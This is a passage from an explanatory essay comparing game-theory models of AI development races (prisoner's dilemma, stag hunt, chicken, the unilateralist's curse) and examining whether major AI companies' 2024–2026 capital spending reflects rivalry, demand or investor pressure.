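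The leader also has to believe that the follower will stop racing once it draws level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts exactly on the threshold. Slowing down for a rival that then races forever would earn the leader about 1.5 per cent less than racing from the start, which is enough to make it refuse to slow down.

Starting too late can also rule out a pause. In my example, at a 10 per cent risk, two companies that are level in the race would stop and wait only if safety research could catch up within about three years and three months. The exact limit depends on the numbers I chose. If catching up would take longer, the companies would do better to keep racing, because waiting is itself dangerous and their profits wouldn't grow in the meantime.

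Secrecy also affects whether pacing lasts. A company that races secretly for a time L, until it deploys the system, gains a lead of L × (1 − g) that its rival can never close. At risks between the two cut-offs, pacing therefore lasts only if L is short enough. In the example, L can be up to about one year at a 6 per cent risk and nearly six years at 10 per cent. Those limits would be a quarter as long if profits, discounting and risk all moved four times as fast. Above the upper cut-off, pacing can last however long L is, and below the lower one, it fails even with perfect openness.

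An outside evaluator with access to unreleased systems could shorten the delay, so both companies might welcome one. But this version of the model assumes that a system is dangerous only after deployment. If a hidden system can cause a disaster while its developer is still testing it, secrecy is more dangerous than the calculation suggests.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), published two months earlier by the same economists, studies companies that can stop but never restart. In its model, stopping ends all further risk, as it would if disaster struck only at some unknown level of capability that existing systems had not reached. If each company can see the other clearly, at least one eventually stops. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each company's belief that the other is rational. With little trust, every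 equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

### If someone will deploy anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two states are about to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and has a probability π of getting a safe system worth V. If the system isn't safe, both states lose D. In the simplest case the second state gets nothing from a safe system, so the payoffs are:

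First: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Being first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

The earlier example had a 60 per cent chance of safety, a prize of 100 and a loss of 200 in a catastrophe. With a deployment cost of 10 added, the first state to deploy expects to lose 30 and the second expects to lose 80, so each tries to be first. Each would do so for any prize above 16.7, although deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 150. Tan calls the range in between, where states deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region. If the loss were 2,000, the upper end would rise to 1,350 and the lower end would stay at 16.7.

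In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a worse risk makes it easier for companies to hold back. It disagrees with Tan's because the two make different assumptions about what happens if a player waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of catastrophe, so waiting protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the danger immediately, and its rival may slow down too.

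Suppose we change Tan's payoffs so that if one state waits, there is a chance q that the other waits too, leaving both with a payoff of zero. Deploying is then better by πV − I − q(1 − π)D, which is 50 − 80q in the example. The catastrophe term no longer cancels out, and waiting is better if q is above 62.5 per cent. A worse catastrophe lowers this threshold. If D, the loss from the catastrophe, is 2,000, waiting is better once q passes 6.25 per cent.

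Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That might fit the last weeks of a race between hostile states, but it is a much worse fit for the years before, when each side can still watch and respond to the other.

Even without mutual restraint, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of a state's decision if the state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, and it then becomes a reason to go faster. In the example, a state that puts its own chance of safety at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50 per cent gains another 20 from being first, because it thinks it would be sparing everyone a more dangerous system. If both states think their own system is the safer one, both hurry.

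Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment, or making the winner share the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the second state receives about 47 per cent of the prize. That share would be hard to enforce against a state that had just gained a decisive advantage, and a state could hardly collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed its courts. Tan replies that liability could still deter a developer, since the developer can't know whether a failure would be small or total.

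A follower may also gain by waiting if the leader's mistake is survivable. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. An early release wins a larger share of the market and reveals whether the product is safe. If the product is dangerous, the company can withdraw it. Because rival products often rely on similar methods, each company can also learn something about its own product from the other's release.

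Two companies can fail in opposite ways. Both may release too early because each fears losing the market, or each may wait to see what happens when the other releases, even when both would earn more by releasing together. For a given advantage to moving first, they rush when the risk is low and wait when it is higher. At still higher risk, neither releases early, which also maximises their joint profits.

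Sometimes the rush is only one of several equilibria, and each company releases early purely because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this case to fear of missing out. A company also has less reason to wait and watch when private testing reveals more than a rival's release would. Companies can learn from a rival's release only because the product can be withdrawn. If the first failure leaves no chance to try again, the follower learns nothing it can use, and the situation is closer to the one Tan describes.

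### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who favour racing tend to see AI as a prisoner's dilemma between states. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes this view and disputes it. The disagreement matters because reassurance could be enough to stop a race in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

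RAND, an American research institute, has published models of both possibilities. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c.

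Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30 per cent. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × 60, or 12. In general it is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is below 12, accelerating pays whatever the other country does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 12, each does best to copy the other. At a cost of 20, for instance, the payoffs are:

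| | Country 2: normal | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: normal** | 70, 70 | 38, 62 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 62, 38 | 50, 50 |

The title of the RAND report therefore describes only half of its result. Its model becomes a stag hunt once both countries think the danger outweighs the advantage of going faster.

Restraint is also harder to sustain when both countries think AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues let the countries develop AI over many rounds and earn something from ordinary progress in each one. Suppose that c is 10, which leaves a temptation of 2 to accelerate, and that each country commits to one policy until AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI arriving in any round is 10 per cent, then for both to hold back, each country has to earn only about 0.2 more per round from normal development than it would from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent,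 it has to earn 2 more.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a gloomier conclusion about the United States and China. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which both would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. New weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the outcome worse. So does repeating the game, which often helps in other models. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

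Opponents of an American crash programme to build superintelligence argue that the race is a **trust dilemma**, another name for the stag hunt. They start from two assumptions that the case for racing also depends on: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states understand this. A rival that saw the United States getting close would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project or even go to war to stop it. A rushed project might also lose control of its system. If these dangers outweigh the value of winning, each state would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

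This argument is strong against anyone who assumes both that the prize is enormous and that the race is fairly safe, because a larger prize gives the loser more reason to fight. But it doesn't prove that the dangers outweigh the prize. A state that expects to win quickly or in secret might think it can avoid a war, and one that trusts its engineers might not fear losing control.

The answer also depends on how much danger a second racer adds. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which considers AI systems that build better AI systems, compares risks that add up with risks that don't. Suppose pressing ahead is worth 1 to whoever does it, and one racer causes an expected harm of 1.5 to both sides. If a second racer adds the same harm, neither side ever gains by pressing ahead. If the second racer adds no further harm, each side does best to copy the other, as in the stag hunt. If each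 racer instead adds a harm of 0.75, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. When the second racer adds more danger than the first, the game can become chicken, as it did for B in the example where the risk was 5 per cent with one racer and 20 per cent with two.

Abraham and colleagues assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, so a country has no reason to hold back once the other has accelerated. A country should then develop at the normal rate only if its confidence that the other will do the same exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. In the example this threshold is 12/c, so a country needs to be 60 per cent confident if the cost c is 20, but only 24 per cent confident if it is 50. A worse catastrophe therefore makes trust easier, but only if both governments believe it would be that bad. A country that puts the cost at 50 has little reason to trust a rival that puts it at 10, because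 that rival will accelerate whatever it expects the first country to do.

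## How do position and beliefs about danger change the best choice?

Rivals usually start from unequal positions, have incomplete information about each other and disagree about how dangerous their race is. Any of these can change whether a state or company's best choice is to match its rival.

### Ahead or behind

Critics of a ban on superintelligence argue, in effect, that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues examine that argument in a model where two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which is ruinous for both. A state that pauses avoids that risk with its own system but is less likely to win.

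Four variables determine the best response. The **capability gap** sets each state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The **winner's advantage**, W, is how much worse it is to come second. The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1, so a C of 5 means a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. **Technological uncertainty**, σ, is low when a little extra speed almost guarantees victory and high when luck matters more.

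Let q be the chance that a state loses if both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1

If its rival races, it should pause only when

C ≥ (0.85 × W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1

B is 0.15/σ, the boost that a racing state gets over a pausing one. Both thresholds rise with q, because a state that expects to lose has more to gain from extra speed. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, they are:

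| State's chance of winning if both do the same | Pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is above | Pauses even against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 16.8 |

When the two states are level, both race if the cost is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does best to copy the other (Trust), as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, both pause (Safe Harmony). If one state is a 90 per cent favourite, both race below 1.0 and both pause above 3.7. In between, the leader pauses and the follower races (Subversion), so there is no range in which each does best to copy the other.

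Suppose the cost is 2 and the favourite pauses. Its chance of winning falls from 90 to 67 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to 5 per cent, because only a win by the follower can now cause one. The follower still races because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent.

A clear lead can also make a mutual pause easier to reach. At a cost of 5, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium when one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning the race. If the states are evenly matched, they might both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

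A pause is also easier if coming second is less bad or luck matters more. When the states are level, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures luck in the race, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

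The model probably makes pausing look too attractive, because a mutual pause has no downside in it. Two states that pause have the same odds against each other as two that race, and neither is worse off for waiting longer for the benefits. A government that expected large economic gains, or faced an election in two years, would pause only to avoid a worse catastrophe than the model requires. The model also ends when one state wins, although the loser might go on to build a dangerous system of its own.

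Much then depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising. They cite researchers' warnings, American opinion polls and government action in 2023, including an executive order by President Biden and a declaration on AI risks signed by 28 countries. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and we can't infer from any of this evidence what value a government would put on C. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

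In reality, a follower can also wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. A state that waits may learn enough to deploy safely, but it also gives its rival time to win.

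The model sets the loss from a disaster at 1 and the loss from a rival's victory at e, called enmity. Enmity is roughly a state's threat exposure divided by its hazard exposure.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a follower expects its rival to win unless it deploys now. Deploying gives it a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The follower counts a disaster as a loss of 1, its rival's win as a loss of e, and its own win as no loss. Compared with letting the rival win, winning avoids a loss of e and a disaster adds a loss of 1 − e. The follower should therefore deploy if 0.4e is greater than 0.1(1 − e), which is true when e is above 0.2. If its chance of winning were only 5 per cent, e would have to be above 0.67.

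The full model has a similar pattern. A follower waits if it is far behind, because its technology probably wouldn't work, or if it would accept its rival's victory. The danger comes from a follower that is close enough to have a chance of success and fears its rival's victory enough to try. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better, so under some conditions an even race is safer than one with such a follower.

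A leader might therefore want such a follower to catch up, as the pausing leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Or the leader might deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. Roussel and colleagues leave out this motive by assuming that a racing leader is just as likely to lose control as a racing follower.

Stafford and colleagues write about states, but the same reasoning suggests that a start-up that is six months behind and running out of money is more worrying than one that is years behind, because it has more reason to gamble.

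Making a technology safer can also raise the overall risk of disaster, because states may start using a version they had been avoiding. In one of the paper's examples, with e at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, they can both hold back from it. Cutting the chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the overall risk, though further safety improvements would bring it down again.

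### Knowing where a rival stands

A state that learns its rival's capability may feel more or less pressure to compete, depending on what it learns. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states with different capabilities that each decide how much performance to give up for safety. The effect of information depends on how **decisive** the race is, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance determines the winner.

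In one example, the race is completely decisive and full safety lowers performance by one unit. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 0.1, and a disaster is worth 0. If both states know that the leader is 0.45 units ahead, the leader can be 50 per cent safe without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. To overtake, the follower would have to be less than 5 per cent safe, so winning would be worth less than 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05.

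A leader that is only 0.09 ahead can reach just 10 per cent safety before the follower is tempted to overtake, while one that is at least 0.9 ahead can be completely safe. News about capabilities therefore makes the race safer if the states turn out to be far apart and more dangerous if they are close.

If each state knows only its own capability, weak states cut corners because they assume they are probably behind, while strong ones are more careful. In a completely decisive race the stronger state wins, so the main danger comes from races in which both states are weak. If each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3, the average chance of disaster in the model is about 13 per cent when each state knows only its own capability and 27 per cent when each also knows its rival's.

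When luck matters more, cutting corners improves the chance of winning less. Rivals that know they are level then become much more careful, while a weak state that can't see its rival changes its behaviour less. In one of the paper's examples, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge once decisiveness falls below 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

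When states don't know even their own capability, they are at least as safe as when each knows only its own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Atomic researchers faced similar uncertainty in 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending far more on the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race becoming more decisive. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised spending anyway.

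The missile race of the late 1950s has been cited as an example of the danger of private knowledge. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States knew that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Yet the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of being behind can't easily explain that growth, although the government may have planned some of it before learning the truth.

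The paper's example of public knowledge speeding up a close race is the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The American programme had been delayed repeatedly, but it put its first satellite into orbit four months later. This supports the prediction about speed more than the one about danger, since a failed satellite launch threatened hardly anyone.

In both cases, the information that mattered was about a rival's capabilities. Learning what a rival has done can instead help both sides hold back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information may help in this way where agreements are possible. For example, a company might let an inspector confirm that it has stopped a training run without revealing how good its existing systems are.

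In the model, how careful the states are also depends on who can cause a disaster. If the eventual loser runs dangerous tests too, both states become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version fits AI better if followers train dangerous systems of their own, whether or not they ever catch up.

### A race played for money

The models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people do by pairing participants online as rival companies. In each round, a player advanced one step by developing safely or 1.5 by developing unsafely, which also paid more in that round. After the fifth round and each later round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth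 £2.

A winner who had played unsafe could lose everything earned in the game to a setback. The risk rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The best strategy depends on that maximum risk. The figures here assume that each player sticks to one choice throughout a game of average length, which is nine rounds. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, playing unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. At 90 per cent, each player does best to match the other. Against a safe rival, a player expects 59 points from playing safe and about 12 from playing unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, a player expects about 5 points from playing safe and about 7 from playing unsafe.

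The researchers registered two main predictions in advance: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that a player's taste for gambles would predict unsafe moves. Neither held. Their main statistical analysis covers 338 participants, who played unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent risk. The share was 64 per cent at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, but the researchers added that group only after seeing how the first participants behaved.

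They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the simplest analysis that included the previous round, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. The statistical model they had registered in advance showed a weaker link, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is much less consistent than the paper's title suggests. When the analysis estimates a single effect of position, players who were ahead appear slightly more likely to play unsafe, though this could be chance. When it allows the effect to depend on both players' previous moves, players who were ahead played unsafe less often, but only if both had just played safe. That result is statistically significant in only one of two versions. If a player had just played unsafe against a safe opponent,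 being ahead was instead estimated to make unsafe play more likely. Unsafe moves also put a player ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from a habit of playing unsafe.

Han and colleagues had studied AI races with evolutionary models, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The experiment's version has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's previous move after starting either safe or unsafe. If players follow earnings closely, the always-unsafe strategy does best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, starting unsafe and then copying does best at 60 per cent, and starting safe and then copying does best at 90 per cent. A high enough private risk therefore favours conditional safety over racing.

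However, the version of the model that best fits the participants' choices contains a lot of randomness. A player comparing two strategies whose average earnings differ by 50 points would switch to the better one only 62 per cent of the time. With that much noise, the model can reproduce average behaviour without showing that people used those four strategies.

For companies, the experiment suggests that copying a rival's risky move can come naturally, even without shareholders or national pride. It can't show that competition caused the unsafe play, because every participant had a rival. How people play for a £2 prize is also weak evidence of how a board would treat a decision worth billions.

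Players in the game also risked only their own earnings. A setback wiped out the winner's earnings and left the loser unharmed, as a failed product might. If one company's mistake could ruin both, a company that copied a risky move would add to the danger it already faced from its rival. We can't tell from the experiment whether people would still copy the move in that case.

### If one side is less worried

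Roussel and colleagues assume that both states put the same cost on a catastrophe, but the paper's thresholds also show what happens if the states disagree. Suppose two states are level, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, and state A puts the cost at 1 while state B puts it at 5. A races whatever B does. B would pause if A paused, but if A raced, B would pause only if it put the cost above 8.9. A's lower estimate therefore leads both to race.

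In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the **unilateralist's curse**. It arises when several actors can each take a step that would affect everyone, and each relies on its own estimate of whether the step would do good. One favourable estimate is enough for the step to happen, so the most optimistic actor can end up deciding for all of them, even if every actor wants what is best for everyone.

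Suppose any of five companies could build an AI system that would bring the world benefits worth 100 if it were safe and losses of 900 if it caused a catastrophe. Building it is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10 per cent. The true risk is 15 per cent, so building it would cause an average net loss of 50. The companies estimate the risk at 6, 12, 15, 18 and 24 per cent. The average of their estimates is correct, and four of the five would hold back, but the company that estimates 6 per cent goes ahead.

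Such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of companies grows. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrongly confident, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent with five companies and 65 per cent with ten. Companies that read the same research probably make similar mistakes, which would lower both figures.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that each actor be less willing to act alone than its own estimate suggests. It could pool evidence with the others, follow the majority, or ask itself why nobody else has acted. In the example, the most optimistic company should infer from the four refusals that its estimate of the danger is probably too low. But the profits from going first give a company a reason to trust a convenient estimate.

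If the optimist (A) won't listen, the cautious developer (B) has to decide whether to match its spending. One reason to match is that B's choice may no longer affect the danger much. If B pauses while A races, B's chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because A will probably win with a system as dangerous as before. By B's own estimates, matching is the better choice. B might also be wrong about the danger, since a pessimist can ignore good evidence as easily as an optimist can.

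The calculation that favours matching assumes that the winner's system is no more dangerous when both sides race than when only one does. If competition raised the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to more than about 17 per cent, B would do better to pause. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to expect some increase. In their model, a state that cares more about avoiding disaster chooses less safety when its rival cares less than when its rival cares equally. Matching also lets the least worried actor set everyone's pace, and gives that actor a new reason not to slow down.

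A cautious company might instead try to keep up while doing more safety work. Suppose its system would be g percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe than the optimist's, and keeping up gives it a probability w of finishing first. If closer competition makes each system h percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, keeping up reduces the overall danger only when w × g is greater than h. For example, if the company has an even chance of finishing first and a safety advantage of eight points, keeping up reduces the danger only if closer competition adds less than four points.

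The cautious company is a poor judge of its own safety advantage, because its rival may be equally convinced of having one. Independent tests of both companies' systems would be better evidence. If the tests didn't show a large enough difference, the company might still have good reason to match its rival's spending to protect its business, but it couldn't claim that matching made the race safer.

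## Are AI developers matching one another's spending?

A company that wants to match its rivals can look up what the largest of them spend, because listed companies publish accounts every quarter. The table gives capital spending (buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment) in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | One quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 44 (Jan–Mar) | about 220 |
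| Alphabet (Google) | 53 | 91 | about 51 (Jul–Sep) | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 45 (Jul–Sep) | about 175 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 35 (Jul–Sep) | 135–145 |
| Tencent | 11 | 11 | 12 (Jul–Sep) | — |
| Alibaba | about 10 | about 17 | 7.5 (Jul–Sep) | — |

Only the last column shows planned spending. The 2024 and 2025 totals come from the companies' accounts, except for Alibaba's 2025 figure, which is the 120 billion yuan that ServerNews' *Сословное право доступа* gives for the twelve months to September 2025. For the latest quarter, Meta (2026) reports $34.9 billion, and ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* gives $45.2 billion for Microsoft. The Chinese figures come from City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*, which also estimates that Google put about 40 per cent of its revenue into AI infrastructure. That would be about $51 billion.

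The four American companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) puts their total for 2026 at $750 billion. Some of this spending has little to do with AI, since Amazon's figure includes warehouses.

Microsoft's spending plan is the least certain. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) put it at $190 billion in the spring, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) put it at $175 billion in November. If Microsoft spent the $40 billion it forecast for the second quarter, it had spent about $117 billion by the end of September and would need to spend another $58 billion in three months to reach even the lower figure.

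OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so their spending plans are contracts. Adding these contracts to the table would count some of the same money twice, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy chips partly to rent them to the two developers. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run until 2045. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

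OpenAI has changed its spending plans so often that a rival trying to match them would have needed three different budgets in about a year. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once spoke of $1.4 trillion, but by February 2026 the target was about $600 billion through 2030, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). A July presentation to investors gave $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone at roughly $50 billion, triple that of 2025.

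### How much of the money buys capability?

Capital spending is a poor guide to capability spending. Alphabet puts about 60 per cent of its budget into servers and the rest into data centres and networks, according to S&P Global (2026), but the same servers can be used to train new models or to answer customers' questions. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

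Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, gives the clearest split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) works out these figures from it, in billions of dollars:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3 times |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9 times |
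| All compute, including free users | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8 times |
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14 times |

About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill went on research and internal use of its systems. This total is broader than capability spending, because it would include safety research and office work done with Claude.

Anthropic did not match OpenAI's research budget in 2025. Epoch AI counts $4.1 billion of training and research compute at Anthropic that year and, in a separate analysis, projects about $9 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic still stayed close to OpenAI in capability, so it either used its compute better or benefited from what others had already learned.

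### Rivals, customers or investors?

The budgets in the first table don't fit any strict form of matching. Amazon spent 2.1 times as much as Meta in 2024 and plans to spend about 1.6 times as much in 2026, yet the gap between them would grow from $44 billion to $80 billion. From 2024 to the 2026 plans, Alphabet's and Meta's budgets rise almost fourfold, while Microsoft's only a little more than doubles.

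AI developers are all increasing their spending steeply. They may be reacting to their rivals, meeting the same surge in demand, or giving investors what they want. An event that affected only one company would help tell these explanations apart. Suppose a lawsuit forced Meta to halve its budget. Companies that were reacting to Meta would probably slow their own spending. Companies responding to demand would keep spending, or spend more to win Meta's users. Companies trying to please investors would cut back only if the news made investors nervous about AI in general.

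The nearest real case is Tencent, which spent less than it had planned in 2025 because it couldn't get enough chips. Its budget barely grew that year, while the budgets of the four American companies rose by 65 per cent. American companies evidently don't base their budgets on Tencent's, though they might still respond if a Chinese company released a much better model.

The timing of two increases in April 2026 also counts against the idea that developers simply react to one another's spending. *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Meta and Alphabet each raised their spending plans by $10 billion on the same evening. All four American companies published their results within two minutes, so neither could have been responding to the other's announcement. Meta's reasons included higher component prices, and its finance chief,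 Susan Li, said it had underestimated how much compute it needed, according to *Big Tech Earnings Report* (Financial Express, 2026). Alphabet's increase partly covered an acquisition.

There is plenty of evidence of demand. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Anthropic ran so short of compute that it bought $5 billion worth at short notice, paying much more than it does under its long contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Some of the demand comes from rivals. When Anthropic grows, Google has to buy more chips to rent to it, so both budgets rise even if neither company fears the other.

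Demand explains Meta's spending less well, because Meta had no cloud business when it raised its plan in April. Nor does it easily explain how Anthropic used its compute. A company that cared only about today's customers, and was turning some of them away, would have moved chips from research to serving them. Anthropic's research and internal use grew twice as fast instead. Anthropic may expect research to win it next year's customers, but it needs a better model next year largely because its rivals will have one.

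Investors have recently pushed against higher spending. In October 2026 Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount, wiping out nearly $500 billion, and Amazon's and Meta's fell too. The Business Times reports that Alphabet and Amazon nevertheless kept to their spending plans. In April investors had rewarded Alphabet and punished Meta for the same $10 billion spending increase, apparently because Alphabet could point to paying customers. Private backers may create different incentives. Amazon reportedly made $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI depend on OpenAI either listing its shares or achieving artificial general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026).

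Shared demand therefore seems to best explain most of the cloud companies' growth, while rivalry seems to better explain Meta's budget and the developers' research. Statistics won't settle the question soon. Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so a reaction to a rival may take more than a year to show, and the boom has lasted only a few years.

### Why executives would rather overspend

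On 23 July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He reasoned that Google could find other uses for spare data centres but might not recover from missing the technology. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument about Meta in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that "the risk is higher on the other side".

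Both assume unequal payoffs. Suppose a company is considering a $100 billion data centre. If it builds and demand never comes, it can recover half the cost by using the site for something else or selling it, so it loses $50 billion. If it doesn't build and demand does come, it loses $300 billion in missed business. Building is therefore the better choice if the chance of strong demand is above 50/350, or about 14 per cent.

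A developer facing the same choice that would go bankrupt if demand failed, losing a firm worth 500, should build only if the chance that demand holds up is above 500/800, or 62.5 per cent. Amodei made roughly this point in a February 2026 interview, when he said a developer that bought compute for tenfold growth could go bankrupt if the growth came a year late. His company, Anthropic, has since signed contracts for several hundred billion dollars more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop", meaning that its AI systems speed up the building of their successors.

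Alibaba's leaders have taken different positions on AI spending. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, warned in March 2025 that American companies were overinvesting. That November, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, dismissed talk of a bubble and considered "aggressive" investment to keep pace with demand and competition, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*.

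The argument for overspending works best when only one company follows it. If several companies each spend an extra $100 billion to avoid falling behind, some of them will fall behind anyway and will still have spent the money. The argument also counts only threat exposure, not the risk that the spending itself creates. Suppose that building the data centre raised the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, and that the catastrophe would destroy a company worth $3,000 billion. The expected loss would be $60 billion, more than the loss from a data centre nobody needs. Altman said in September 2026 that even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable" (Saini and Wang, 2026, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). If executives take risks of that size seriously, they can't weigh only the risk of underinvesting.

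### Who can afford to be wrong?

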